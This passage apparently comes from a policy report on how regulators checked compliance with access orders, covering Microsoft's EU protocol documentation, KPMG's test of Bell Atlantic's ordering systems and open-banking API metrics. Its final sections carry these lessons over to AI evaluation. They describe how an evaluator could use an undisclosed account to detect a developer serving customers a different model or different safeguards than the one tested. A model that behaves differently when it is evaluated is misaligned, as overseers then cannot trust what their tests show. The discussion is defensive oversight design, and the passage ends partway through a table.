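In February 2006 the company filed a 75-page response. Microsoft (2006) reported that hundreds of people had worked more than 30,000 hours on over 12,000 pages, and that licensees could have 500 hours of technical support. These figures measure effort and do not show whether a programmer could work from the documentation.

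The response included better evidence, a 49-page report by five computer science professors from Britain and Germany. Microsoft quoted them as judging the information complete and accurate "to the extent that this can be reasonably achieved". The professors and Barrett could both be right about whether the documents were adequate only if they meant different things by "adequate", and the professors' qualification allows for that. Someone may sincerely consider a document as complete as anyone could reasonably expect, even if a programmer still can't build a server from it.

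When the Commission announced the fine in July 2006, Microsoft said that it had received a clear definition of the requirements only that April and had met nearly all of them within three months. According to its *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), it had more than 300 employees on the work, and the last delivery was due 12 days later. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, rejected this account in *Speech Neelie Kroes op persconferentie over op te leggen boetes aan Microsoft* (2006). She called the 2004 decision "crystal clear" because it required specifications from which others could develop interoperable products.

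Both sides had a point. The 2004 decision stated the result Microsoft had to achieve but included no template showing how much to write about each message, and progress sped up once the company and the trustee had agreed on one. But Microsoft had known since June 2005 that the Commission's experts wanted effects and sequences described, and it could have proposed a template itself. The lesson for anyone drafting an order is to attach a worked example, which makes it harder for a firm to claim confusion and for an authority to raise its demands later.

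### Source code as a substitute

In January 2006 Microsoft offered to license all the Windows Server source code that implemented the protocols, as eWeek reported. A programmer can in principle find every behaviour of a system in its source code, but the Commission did not accept the offer as a way to fix the documentation. The 2004 decision had required specifications, and source code shows only one company's way of implementing them.

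Suppose Microsoft's protocols had an error like the invented code 17, after which a program should retry in two seconds. Someone reading Microsoft's source code would see the two-second wait but might not be able to tell whether the server requires it or a programmer just picked a round number. A rival that copies every such detail to be safe reproduces Microsoft's arbitrary choices as well as the protocol's requirements. The rival's engineers may also have to prove later that they did not copy the code they had read.

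Microsoft's consultants at PwC had played down the value of source code in October 2005, when they defended the price of the documentation by comparing it with licences that included code. They argued that the code was "not significantly additive to the value obtained from the documentation". Three months later, Microsoft offered code to supplement documentation that the trustee had found unusable. In the United States, too, few licensees took up a similar offer.

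### The fine for inadequate documents

The Commission fined Microsoft in two steps. Its decision of 10 November 2005 gave the company until 15 December to comply and threatened a penalty of up to €2 million for each day after that. The threat covered both inadequate documents and unreasonable prices. The Commission then had to bring charges, hear Microsoft's reply and consult national authorities before it could set the amount.

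It did so on 12 July 2006, for the documents alone. The penalty ran from 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006, which is 187 days, at €1.5 million a day:

187 × €1.5 million = €280.5 million

The European Commission's *12 juli* (2006) explains why the daily fine was €1.5 million, three-quarters of the €2 million ceiling. Nobody can build a server without adequate documents, whatever their price, so the Commission assigned the larger part of the ceiling to Microsoft's failure to supply them and reserved the rest for the dispute over price. It also raised the ceiling to €3 million a day from August. According to Kroes, the Commission had never before had to fine a company for disobeying an antitrust decision.

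The fine was large in absolute terms but small relative to Microsoft's revenue. The company took in an average of €85.7 million a day in the year to June 2005, so the daily fine of €1.5 million was about 1.75 percent of a day's revenue, and the total penalty equaled just over three days' revenue. The law allowed a daily fine of up to 5 percent, or €4.28 million.

But the server business is a better comparison, because Microsoft stood to gain from delay there. The division that included it earned about €6.2 million a day in operating income at the same exchange rate, and the fine would have taken roughly a quarter of that. The division also sold other products, so the fine would presumably have been a larger share of the profits from work group servers alone. Whether delay was still profitable depends on how many sales Microsoft would have lost to rivals with good documentation, which nobody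 knows.

Microsoft assigned far more people to the work after the Commission threatened the fine. Kroes regretted that the company had not done so two years earlier. The threat probably helped, but Microsoft was also starting its American rewrite that spring, and the two efforts can't be separated.

Barrett and Microsoft then reviewed and edited the new documents together. Microsoft (2006) announced that there were more than 100 of them, totalling 8,500 pages, when it opened them to potential licensees in November. That is about 3,500 pages fewer than the company had claimed in February, although the two totals may not cover quite the same material. Agence Europe's *Microsoft provides information on Windows interfaces according to Commission requirement* (2006) reported that IT specialists would check whether the new set was useful for writing compatible software. EUbusiness (2007) reported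 that the trustee was still testing it in March 2007. The Commission never imposed another penalty for the quality of the documents.

### The fine for price

A firm can comply with an order to disclose and still keep rivals out by charging too much. In late 2005 Microsoft asked licensees for 4.25 percent of their net revenue from server products in return for the documents covering all the protocols, with a minimum of $25 and a maximum of $475 per server. A licence that included patents cost twice as much. By November 2005 nobody had signed a licence. One company told the Commission that the full licence would cost it tens of millions of dollars a year, and another put the royalties at a quarter of its operating margin.

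The Commission accepted that Microsoft could charge for valuable technology it had invented, but not for the technology's "strategic value", meaning what rivals would pay simply because most offices ran Windows. Microsoft agreed to that principle, but the two sides then argued about how to apply it. The Commission allowed more than a nominal charge only if Microsoft had created the technology itself, the technology was innovative, and the price was in line with the market price of comparable technology.

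PwC tried to meet the last condition by searching for similar licences. It found 257 and discarded those that had no published financial terms, were free, or covered publicly available technology, which left 155. A technical screen reduced these to 11, of which PwC considered two the best match. Their royalties ran from 10 to 15 percent, so Microsoft's seemed low by comparison.

The Commission pointed out that excluding free licences from the comparison guarantees a market rate above zero, and that companies commonly gave away interoperability protocols of this kind. The two closest matches also included source code, so they were licences for a different product. PwC replied that it had excluded no licence solely for being free, but it did not supply the agreements that would have shown this.

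The European Commission checked Microsoft's claims of innovation one protocol at a time. It recorded what Microsoft said was new and when the company had introduced it, then looked for earlier published technology that did the same thing. For example, Microsoft claimed as new a method, dated April 2004, of wrapping a user's security identifiers in a token written in SAML, a standard format for passing login information between systems. The Commission compared this with SAML 1.0, which a standards body had adopted in November 2002. It judged the method obvious to a skilled person and marked it "non-innovative" in its table of findings.

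This is close to the test a patent examiner applies, and it shares the weakness that many ideas look obvious once explained. But it gave Microsoft specific findings to contest, and in that respect was fairer than a general verdict that the price was too high. The Commission, advised by the trustee, concluded that "a very large part" of the unpatented information lacked innovation, according to EUbusiness's report on the second penalty in February 2008.

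Microsoft had by then changed its terms. It had been asking for 2.98 percent of revenue for the unpatented information. In May 2007 it reduced this to 0.5 percent for sales in Europe, and on 22 October it replaced the percentage with a single payment of €10,000. The penalty covered the 488 days before that last change, according to Agence Europe's *Commission imposes penalty payments on Microsoft*.

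| | Penalty of July 2006 | Penalty of February 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | Incomplete and inaccurate documents | Unreasonable price for unpatented information |
| Period | 16 December 2005 to 20 June 2006 | 21 June 2006 to 21 October 2007 |
| Days | 187 | 488 |
| Amount | €280.5 million | €899 million |
| Average per day | €1.5 million | €1.84 million |
| Daily ceiling | €2 million | €2 million, then €3 million from August 2006 |

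Out-Law quoted Kroes as saying that charging so much had "effectively rendered the offer of the information pointless". A small company gets little benefit from a document it can't afford.

Microsoft appealed against the 2008 penalty, and in June 2012 the General Court (formerly the Court of First Instance) reduced it from €899 million to €860 million. The court did so because the Commission had accepted, in a letter of 1 June 2005, that Microsoft could stop licensees from publishing their source code until the courts had ruled on the original decision. According to the European Commission (2012), the judgment "essentially upholds" the penalty. It was the first ruling on a penalty of this kind.

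### How the trustee lost his powers

The trustee could demand information from Microsoft, enter its premises, question its employees and inspect its source code without going through the Commission. Arnold & Porter (2007) noted that he could issue opinions on his own initiative or at a third party's request, and Microsoft paid for all his work. He also spoke to the rivals who stood to benefit from the documents Microsoft had to disclose. According to Out-Law, the Commission had to defend those conversations in March 2006, saying they were part of his duties and not collusion.

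On 17 September 2007 the Court of First Instance upheld the order to disclose but struck down this part of the arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4.3.2009 on the deletion of Article 7* (2009) gives the court's reasoning. The Commission could hire an expert to advise it, but it could not delegate its powers of investigation to a private individual, because the law gave them to the Commission alone. It also had no legal basis for charging a company for monitoring.

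The American committee had similar access at Microsoft's expense, and no court struck that down, because Microsoft had accepted those terms in a settlement. An authority needs a law that allows it to impose a monitor without the firm's consent.

The Commission refunded the trustee's costs and paid for his work itself from then on. In March 2009 it abolished the post, partly because EU procurement rules no longer suited a standing trustee with a staff. It decided instead to hire technical experts by contract as needed, and expected their advice to be of similar quality.

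An expert probably doesn't need independent access to judge the documents, since Barrett needed no right of entry to find that a programmer could not use them. Such access is more useful for finding protocols that nobody has documented. The American committee found several by searching the source code, but an expert without independent access would first have to persuade the Commission to use its own powers to obtain that code.

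### The Samba agreement

Samba is free software that lets computers running Linux and similar systems act as file and print servers for Windows PCs. Its developers had been working out Microsoft's protocols by experiment since the early 1990s, and they were among the competitors the order should have helped most. But they publish their source code and charge nothing for it, so they could not accept a licence that banned publication or took a share of revenue. In July 2006 a lawyer for the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) complained that all of Microsoft's proposals had been "deliberately exclusive of Samba" (FSFE, *Commission to Microsoft*).

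On 20 December 2007, two months after the price fell to €10,000, a non-profit foundation acting for Samba and other free software projects paid the fee and signed an agreement with Microsoft. The developers had to keep the documents confidential but could publish the programs they wrote from them. After 15 years of reverse engineering, they could judge the value of such documents better than almost anyone outside Microsoft, and they thought these were worth having. But the low price and much improved terms may explain the agreement at least as well as the quality of the documents does.

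Samba's later work is better evidence. Sun Microsystems, whose complaint started the European case, had wanted its servers to act as domain controllers, the machines that check passwords and manage user accounts across a Windows network. In December 2012 Samba released version 4.0, which could do that job for networks using Microsoft's Active Directory. The developers credited Microsoft's published documentation and thanked the company's engineers for helping with the documents and testing the software. They had started on the new version years before they signed, so their success does not show that a newcomer could have built it from the documents alone.

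## Trials by a stand-in customer: opening the American telephone networks

In both Microsoft cases the experts worked mainly from documents, and Microsoft knew who they were. American telephone regulators tried a test closer to ordinary business. In New York, consultants posed as a new telephone company, followed the dominant company's instructions to connect to its ordering system, and sent it orders for lines. The dominant company passed the test in August 1999. By the following February, its real rivals were complaining about more than 4,000 orders a day.

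### The bargain in section 271

AT&T once ran both the long-distance network and most local telephone service in the United States. In 1984 it gave up the local business to settle a federal antitrust suit. The settlement barred the regional companies that took over local service from offering most long-distance service, because a company that owned the only wire into a house could have given its own long-distance service better connections than its rivals got.

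Under section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which replaced that ban, a regional company could sell long-distance service to customers in a state once it had opened its local network there to competitors. The company had to satisfy a 14-point checklist, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days to decide on its application, after consulting the Justice Department and the state's regulator. The process grew out of the antitrust break-up, but it was sector regulation, and nobody had to prove an antitrust violation.

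A rival that leased parts of the regional company's network, or resold its service, depended on that company's operations support systems, which were the databases, software and staff the company used to take orders, connect lines, repair faults and issue bills. Suppose a New York customer wanted to leave Bell Atlantic, the regional company there, for a rival. The rival would look up the customer's current services, often with the customer still on the phone, and send Bell Atlantic an order. Bell Atlantic was then supposed to acknowledge the order and either confirm it with an installation date or reject it. After doing the work, it was supposed to send one notice that the line was ready and another that it had updated its billing records. If the rival billed the customer before the second notice arrived, the customer might get bills from both companies.

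The FCC required parity when Bell Atlantic gave competitors access to a function it also performed for its own retail customers. For other kinds of access, Bell Atlantic had to give an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete". Order notices fell under this looser standard because Bell Atlantic did not send them to its own retail staff.

### How KPMG posed as a telephone company

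Bell Atlantic agreed in April 1998 to pay for an independent test. The state regulator, the New York Public Service Commission, hired the consulting firm KPMG to run the test and supervised its work. The FCC's *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999), the order approving the company's entry into long distance, describes what the testers did.

KPMG acted as the imaginary rival's operations department, placing and tracking orders, reporting faults and checking bills. Hewlett-Packard acted as the computer department and built the software that exchanged messages with Bell Atlantic's ordering interface. The two firms used test accounts in telephone exchanges across the state. They sent some orders with deliberate errors, cancelled others and changed others partway through. KPMG also loaded the interface to 150 percent of the highest hourly volume Bell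 Atlantic had reported. Over 15 months, KPMG evaluated 855 items, including documentation, help desks and the way Bell Atlantic announced changes to its software.

KPMG followed a rule it called "test until you pass". Its consulting arm later patented a version of the procedure. The patent, *Testing an operational support system (OSS) of an incumbent provider* by Eringis, Sears and colleagues, sets out the steps. When the phone company fails a criterion, the tester writes an "exception" describing the failure and how it could harm competitors. The company may dispute the facts. If the exception stands, the company says how it will fix the problem, and the tester runs that part of the test again. This repeats until the company passes or the time allowed for the test runs out. According to Bell Atlantic, KPMG had written 49 exceptions by the time of its draft report.

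The rule is good for repairing a system, and regulators in other states adopted it. Channel Futures' *New Group Tests US WEST's Support Systems* quotes one of them as saying that it meant success would drive the project, "not the calendar". But a pass after several attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. Suppose an intermittent fault gives the system a 30 percent chance of passing on any one attempt, and the company's fixes do nothing. The system's chance of passing at least once in five attempts is still 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A tester can guard against this by requiring several passes in a row and publishing the results of the first attempts.

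### Bell Atlantic knew which orders were tests

A stand-in customer is most useful when the company cannot tell it from a real one. KPMG could not manage that in New York, because its orders arrived over dedicated circuits and Bell Atlantic knew who owned each circuit. It relied on four safeguards instead:

- Bell Atlantic could give the testers only documents that were available to all competitors.
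- The state regulator's staff listened to telephone calls between the testers and Bell Atlantic.
- Competitors could join conference calls.
- KPMG observed the service that real competitors were getting during the same period.

The first three made it harder to give the testers extra help, but a clerk could still have processed their orders first. Only the fourth could have revealed that, and only if the real orders were similar enough to compare.

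In *Verizon Virginia, Inc. OSS Evaluation Project* (2002), a later report on the same company under its new name, KPMG Consulting acknowledged that conditions might be different during the test, including conditions the company could control, such as the level of service. KPMG assumed for its comparisons that there were no such differences.

### What the trial found and what it missed

KPMG concluded in its final report of 6 August 1999 that the systems could handle the order volumes reasonably expected from competitors. In Bell Atlantic's *Independent Auditor's Final Report Shows New York Local Network Open to Competitors* (1999), the company's group president for New York said the report left no doubt that "we serve our wholesale customers well every day".

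The report found problems that a reader of the manuals would probably have missed. Bell Atlantic gave competitors a practice system to test their software before using it on real orders. KPMG found that this system did not behave enough like the live one, so an order that succeeded in testing could still fail when placed for real. Bell Atlantic built a new practice system, and competitors used it successfully for a software release that October. KPMG also found that Bell Atlantic had issued documentation on time for only three of the 19 software changes it initiated in the first half of 1999. Between August and October it did so for eight out of ten, still short of the state's 95 percent standard.

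In its evaluation of the application, the Department of Justice (1999) considered the test valuable but too narrow, because KPMG had concentrated on the computer systems and had not fully assessed the orders that Bell Atlantic's staff processed by hand. KPMG found that 85 percent of orders for local loops, the wires that run to customers' premises, could pass through the system without manual work. In August 1999 only 17 percent of real loop orders did. The test underestimated how much work would fall to Bell Atlantic's clerks, perhaps because real competitors sent messier or more complicated orders than KPMG did. The clerks were slow, and in September they correctly entered only 42 percent of the orders they handled.

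KPMG's retest of "hot cuts" was narrower still. In a hot cut, technicians move a working line from Bell Atlantic's switch to a rival's, and a mistake can leave the customer with no dial tone. KPMG had found that the technicians did not reliably follow the procedure. KPMG watched them for two more weeks in June and reported that they now followed the procedure 97 percent of the time. But it did not check the steps due before the day of the move, or whether the line worked afterwards.

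MCI WorldCom, a competitor of Bell Atlantic, argued that KPMG could not judge how well Bell Atlantic filled orders because KPMG had no real customers. MCI WorldCom had an interest in a harder test, but the hot-cut retest supports its argument. MCI WorldCom proposed that real competitors run their own orders alongside KPMG's, as it had done in New York.

The Justice Department advised the FCC that Bell Atlantic should fix the remaining problems before selling long-distance service. It warned that heavy reliance on manual work could lead to service failures if orders increased quickly. The FCC approved the application anyway on 21 December 1999. It regarded real commercial use as the best evidence that a system worked, and by Bell Atlantic's estimate competitors already served more than 1.1 million lines in the state.

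### Lost orders in early 2000

Bell Atlantic began selling long-distance service in New York on 5 January 2000. A month later the FCC began investigating competitors' missing orders. It called an order "lost" if Bell Atlantic could not find it and told the competitor to send it again, and "mishandled" if Bell Atlantic had the order but failed to send a required notice on time.

The FCC's *Bell Atlantic-New York Authorization Under Section 271 of the Communications Act* (2000) gives the number of orders for which competitors filed trouble tickets (fault reports). The daily averages below follow from those totals.

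| Period | Orders in trouble tickets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 33,000 | 1,100 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 | 1,900 |
| January 2000 | More than 86,000 | 2,800 |
| 1–11 February | 48,000 | 4,400 |
| 12–19 February | 28,133 | 3,500 |
| 20–23 February | 18,454 | 4,600 |

The FCC found signs that Bell Atlantic's service had deteriorated after the company entered the long-distance market. But the company may not have simply stopped trying once it had approval, because the daily number of orders in trouble tickets had already risen by about three-quarters between November and December, when it still had reason to impress the FCC. Growth in orders probably explains at least part of that increase. Without the total number of orders for each month, nobody can tell how much came from higher volume and how much from worse service.

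KPMG's volume test could not guarantee against this, because it compared the load with the busiest hour so far, when competitors were only starting to market their services. A system can also handle a busy hour and still lose a small share of its orders every day for months. AT&T drew a lesson from New York when Virginia planned its own test. It asked for a test based on an 18-month forecast of demand, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission.

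Bell Atlantic changed its hardware, software and procedures in February and early March. Channel Futures' *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y* reported AT&T's allegation that the ordering system had collapsed and that Bell Atlantic had not tested the replacement. If so, KPMG's results no longer described the system competitors were using. Bell Atlantic also moved staff and money from Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania to deal with the problem, which delayed the tests in those states.

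### The settlement

The FCC and Bell Atlantic settled on 9 March 2000. The company denied any violation but paid $3 million and agreed to report its performance every week, with a sworn statement from a corporate officer. If its average on three new measures stayed below 90 percent for two consecutive weeks, it would pay another $4 million. A third week would cost $8 million more and a fourth $12 million, for a possible total of $27 million. Instead of making a further payment, it could stop marketing long-distance service and signing up new customers until it had met the target for two weeks.

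The measures covered how quickly Bell Atlantic cleared trouble tickets, confirmed or rejected orders, and sent the final billing notice. Because the scores were averaged, the company could score 100 percent on two measures and only 70 percent on the third and still reach 90. It could also clear a ticket just by asking the competitor to send the order again. The FCC partly addressed this by tracking how many of these repeat orders Bell Atlantic's system rejected as duplicates, which would suggest that the originals had never been lost. But that figure affected only when the settlement would end, not the payments.

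Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented. She wanted Bell Atlantic to show why the FCC should not suspend its right to sell long-distance service to new customers. A suspension would have restored the original incentive, which was the prospect of entering the long-distance market. The Justice Department had argued in November that this prospect would move the company faster than any penalty imposed after entry.

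### Automatic credits

New York already had a plan to stop Bell Atlantic from backsliding. If the company's figures fell below set standards, it had to credit money to competitors' bills. Competitors did not have to bring a case to get the credits, which matters to a small company that can't afford one. The credits could reach $269 million in the first year and $235 million in later years.

The maximum for any one failure was much smaller. Had the plan been in force in June 1999, Bell Atlantic would have owed the maximum for poor hot-cut performance, $787,037, which is about 3.5 percent of one month's share of the first-year total. The company could also ask the state regulator to adjust its results on several grounds, including unusual behaviour by competitors, and the Department of Justice expected disputes and delay.

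The lost orders exposed a less obvious weakness in the state's measure of timely confirmations, which counted only orders that Bell Atlantic had confirmed. If competitors send 1,000 valid orders, and the company loses 200 and confirms the other 800, 780 of them on time, its score is 780 ÷ 800, or 97.5 percent. The FCC therefore based one of its new measures on all the orders received, apart from a few exclusions such as cancelled orders, and described it as a measure of "completeness not timeliness". In the example, the company could score no higher than 80 percent on this measure. Automatic credits work only for failures that are measured. Channel Futures reported that New York later added measures to its plan.

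### A stand-in customer for an AI model

An AI evaluator could use the same method by opening an ordinary paid account that the developer does not connect with the evaluator. It would send the same prompts through this account and its official one, at the same times and with the same settings, and compare the answers, refusals, speeds and error rates. Because replies to the same prompt vary, the evaluator would need a statistical comparison to tell whether both accounts reached the same model. If the developer had agreed to switch off safeguards on the official account, the evaluator would also need an official account with the ordinary settings, since otherwise the comparison might show only the agreed difference.

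Staying anonymous could be difficult, because a few hundred questions about nerve agents would identify an evaluator about as well as a dedicated circuit identified KPMG. The evaluator could mix its test prompts with ordinary work or spread them over several accounts. It could also ask real customers to run some of the prompts, much as MCI WorldCom ran its own orders beside KPMG's.

None of this is possible before release, when a model has no ordinary customers and the developer knows which outsiders have access. Once the model is public, the evaluator can repeat some of its earlier tests through the undisclosed account to check whether customers are getting the model it tested. It would have to repeat the check after each update, because a developer can change a model as easily as Bell Atlantic changed its ordering software.

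## Conformance tests and published performance figures: access to bank accounts

KPMG's trial in New York took 15 months and tested Bell Atlantic's ordering system as it stood in 1999. Bank regulators in the UK and the EU have relied more on checks that can run every day, such as automated tests of a bank's interface and published figures for its uptime, speed and failures. The figures for large British banks are now very good, but an interface can answer almost every request within half a second and still discourage customers from using it.

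### The order and the body that wrote the standard

Suppose a customer wants one budgeting app to show her accounts at three banks. Without an API, she may have to give the app her passwords so that it can log in as her and copy what is on the page, a practice called screen-scraping. If the banks provide APIs, she logs in at each bank herself, and the app then requests her balance and transactions under its own name. An API can also let a payment company start a transfer from her account to a shop.

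The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to provide such interfaces. The CMA's *Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017* (2017) explains that it followed a market investigation that found competition problems in current accounts for individuals and small businesses. The CMA did not have to show that any bank had broken the law. Out-Law News' *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking* reported that the banks had until 13 January 2018 to develop two common standards, one for information that anyone could use and the other for account data and payments.

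The order also provided for an Implementation Entity to agree and maintain the standards, and for a trustee to move the work forward on an agreed timetable. The entity, usually called OBIE, is a private company whose legal name is Open Banking Limited. The nine banks pay for it, but the CMA determined its governance, composition and budget, according to OBIE.

A common standard makes completeness much easier to check than it was in the Microsoft cases. Every bank has to implement the same published list of functions, so a checker can see when one is missing. The remaining risk is that the standard itself omits a function, in which case all nine banks can leave it out and no conformance test will cover it. Banks that pay for the standard may also prefer a short one. The CMA's *Lessons Learned Review* counted governance at the entity among the project's key risks.

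### Conformance tests and certificates

A conformance suite sends an interface a fixed series of requests and checks each reply against the standard. To test balance requests, it might send a valid one and check that the reply has the amount, currency and date in the right fields. It would then send one with an expired permission and check that the bank refuses it with the right error code. API Evangelist's *CMA Open Banking Order* lists OBIE's tasks as including writing the specification, running conformance and operating a directory.

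A bank can rerun a test suite after every software release at little cost. A certificate covers only the version that passed, and the next release may break something. Whoever issues the certificate also has to know that the bank tested the system its customers use, not a practice version like Bell Atlantic's.

Whether a bank passes also depends on what the tests cover. A suite that uses a test account with 20 transactions will not reveal that requests fail for a shop with 20,000. It may confirm that the customer has to log in before the bank releases her data, but not detect that she has to log in three times.

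### Directions to late banks

Automated tests are little use when a bank has not yet built the function. The CMA dealt with lateness by issuing directions, which are formal instructions to a named bank. In December 2017 RBS asked for more time because business customers on its Bankline platform would not have open banking until 12 February 2018, a month after the deadline. The CMA responded with *Directions for RBS 2017* (2017).

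On 1 April 2019 the CMA issued directions to five banks, mainly over delays to functions for mobile apps. According to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019), the trustee had recommended the directions, and the other four banks had met the deadline. Their success made it harder for the five to argue that the timetable was impossible, whereas Microsoft's regulators had no similar company to compare it with.

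The work still took years. According to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*, six of the nine banks had implemented all the requirements by January 2023. A later CMA letter indicates that Danske Bank became the seventh that October. The CMA had itself moved some dates, including the deadline for one type of recurring payment, which it extended to July 2022.

### Uptime in 2019 and 2026

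Growth Street, a lender to small businesses, calculated from OBIE's published data that open banking was available only 83 percent of the time in the first quarter of 2019, with 5,000 hours of downtime, according to FF News' *Open Banking Revolution on hold as Banks fail to prioritise fixing outages*. Growth Street was not neutral, since lenders use open banking to assess borrowers, but its two figures are consistent. Downtime of 17 percent over a quarter is about 367 hours per interface, so 5,000 hours would correspond to about 14 interfaces.

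The monthly figures for 2026 are much better. They come from Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats*, which covered nine banking groups and 19 brands in September.

| | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, unweighted | 98.89% | 99.51% |
| Availability, weighted | 99.81% | 99.79% |
| Average response time | 361 ms | 327 ms |
| Failed calls | 0.60% | 0.48% |
| Successful calls | 2.54 billion | 2.92 billion |

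An interface is down for about four hours a day at 83 percent availability and about seven minutes a day at 99.51 percent. Growth Street may have calculated its average differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even a failure rate of 0.48 percent in September meant about 14 million failed calls.

The two availability figures differ because they count an interface's endpoints differently. Each endpoint is an address for a particular function, such as reading a balance or starting a payment. The unweighted figure uses each bank's worst endpoint each day, however few calls it receives, while the weighted figure counts each endpoint in proportion to its traffic.

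For example, suppose 95 percent of a bank's calls are requests for balances and 5 percent are payments. The balance endpoint is up all day, while the payment endpoint is up 90 percent of the time:

weighted availability = (0.95 × 100%) + (0.05 × 90%) = 99.5%

unweighted availability = 90%

The weighted figure would be more useful to a budgeting app, and the unweighted one to a payment company. The two measures can also show opposite trends. Between March and September 2026, availability improved by 0.62 percentage points on the unweighted measure but fell slightly on the weighted one.

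National averages also hide bad months at single banks. Open Banking Limited reported that the payment endpoints at RBS had an unweighted availability of 86.66 percent in March, or about four days of downtime. The weighted average for all the banks that month was 99.81 percent. The figures for individual banks show the RBS problem, which is a good reason to publish them.

### Who counts the failures

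The banks supply the data behind these averages, and a firm that defines its own measure has even more freedom over what it reports. Revolut's *API metrics* defines daily uptime as the percentage of minutes in which the technical error rate was below 5 percent. An interface that failed 4 percent of requests all day would therefore score 100 percent. Revolut also publishes the error rate, so a reader can spot this, but someone comparing only uptime would miss it.

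In an extreme case from Bahrain, Khaleeji Bank's *API Performance Summary Reports (Q3 2025)* (2025) lists 100 percent uptime for the account information interface, but also an average of ten seconds to handle a request and an error rate of 43 percent. The bank did not break down the errors, and some may have been the callers' own mistakes, but few app developers would call that interface fully available.

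Figures from the companies that use the interfaces would provide a check on the banks' returns. Open Banking Limited's *Availability and performance* encourages these companies to report, but no regulator requires them to. Open Banking Limited's *TPP MI Data Reporting Requirements v4.0 Draft 1* argues that such data would measure availability as users experience it and allow a comparison with the banks' returns.

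Outsiders can also send their own test calls. Finextra's *Open banking* reports that the monitoring firm APIContext sent about eight million calls to 29 British bank brands in the year to June 2024. Each brand received roughly one call every two minutes, often enough to catch most sustained outages. But APIContext tested the endpoints that handle customers' consent, so its results might not reveal a fault that affected only payments.

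### The EU's parity rule and the fallback channel

The EU's revised Payment Services Directive gave licensed companies access to bank accounts with the customer's consent. The companies needed no contract with the bank, which in practice prevented banks from charging for access (Council of the EU, 2026). Detailed technical standards applied from 14 September 2019. They required a bank's dedicated interface for these companies to be as available and perform as well as the channel its own customers used, and banks had to publish quarterly statistics on the availability and performance of both.

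Published performance figures make parity measurable, and an outsider can check some of them by opening an account. Santander's *Our performance and availability* compares its open banking interface with its website and mobile app. From April to June 2026, the open banking interface handled payment requests in roughly 150 to 300 milliseconds, while the website took 700 to 800. The comparison slightly favours the open banking interface, because an app that uses it still has to display the result after the bank has answered.

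Parity with the bank's own website is a weak standard if that website is poor. Open Banking Limited's *Availability and performance* therefore recommended fixed benchmarks as well, based on the best-performing endpoints of the nine British banks at the end of 2018. A fixed benchmark also stops a bank from meeting the parity test by letting its own website get worse, though few banks would inconvenience all their customers to hinder a third-party app.

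The EU standards also required a fallback channel. If the dedicated interface failed, other companies could get in through the bank's ordinary online banking pages, provided they identified themselves. A bank could escape this duty only by satisfying its national regulator on four points:

- The interface met the performance rules.
- The companies that would use it had been able to test it and were satisfied with the design.
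- They had used it widely for at least three months.
- The bank had fixed problems without undue delay.

The exemption put the burden of proof on the bank, and use by real companies is harder to fake than a good score on the bank's own test. But a small bank could build an excellent interface that nobody had a reason to use, and a company might use a bad interface because it needed the bank's customers.

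### Obstacles in the customer's path

Most of the remaining trouble arose when customers logged in. In a redirect, the budgeting app sends the customer to the bank's website or app to prove who she is, and the bank then sends her back. This can take seconds if her phone opens the bank's app and she uses her fingerprint, but it takes much longer if the phone opens a web page that asks for a username, a password and an account number.

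The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, issued an opinion on such obstacles in June 2020. According to EBA (2020), the opinion clarified when a compulsory redirect counts as an obstacle. Tink, a company that connects apps to banks, describes the main problems in *What the EBA putting its foot down on PSD2 API obstacles*. Some banks did not let a third-party app open the bank's own app, although their customers could log in through the bank's app. Others asked customers to prove their identity more than once, or added unnecessary screens asking them to confirm their consent.

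Tink would benefit from fewer steps, and banks have a legitimate reason to guard against fraud. But the bank's own login is a fair comparison, because the bank already considers it safe enough for the same account. One response to an EBA consultation, *Response to consultation on the Guidelines on the conditions to be met*, similarly complained that many British banks exceeded the three pages, seven clicks and three fields in OBIE's design.

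If 15 percent of customers give up at each unnecessary login step, three such steps leave 0.85³, or about 61 percent, of those who would otherwise have finished. The bank's failure rate does not change, because a customer who closes the page sends no failed request. A better measure would divide completed logins by those started and compare the result with the same ratio for the bank's own channel. The app's developer has the count of customers who started, so the regulator would need figures from both the developer and the bank.

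In February 2021 the EBA followed up with its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on supervisory actions* (2021), on how national authorities should get the obstacles removed. Five years later, according to the Council of the EU text, there were still "many unjustified obstacles", and supervisors were unsure which practices the rules prohibited.

### The new EU payment regulation

That text is the compromise version of a new Payment Services Regulation. It turns much of the EBA's work into a list of 12 prohibited obstacles, which can be extended. Banks may not check the consent a customer has given to another company, or make her log in with more steps than they require on their own channel. They may not force a redirect if their interface lacks any of the login methods they offer customers directly. National authorities must make banks remove any listed obstacle immediately.

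The regulation also requires banks to publish the share of requests that succeed every quarter, alongside availability figures for their own customer channel. An interface is presumed unavailable if five consecutive requests produce a server error or no answer within 30 seconds. That rule is good at catching a complete outage but not an unreliable interface. If one request in ten fails at random, the chance that a given run of five will all fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The quarterly success rate would reveal the problem, but only months later.

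The regulation bans screen-scraping outright and, with few exceptions, will require other companies to use the dedicated interface. This is safer for customers because their passwords stay with the bank. But companies will no longer be able to fall back on screen-scraping when the interface works badly, so they will depend more on regulators to act quickly.

The European Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed text of the payment services reform by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. As of 2 November, it still needed Parliament's second reading, signature and publication (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Most of it applies 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts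 published*), so banks probably have until late 2028 to comply.

### Figures for access to an AI model

An AI developer could run a conformance suite each morning to check that an evaluator's account still has the promised features, such as raw reasoning or the option to switch off a filter. It could also publish a few performance figures. The definitions matter as much as they do for banks:

| Figure | What to count | A misleading version |
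|---|---|---|
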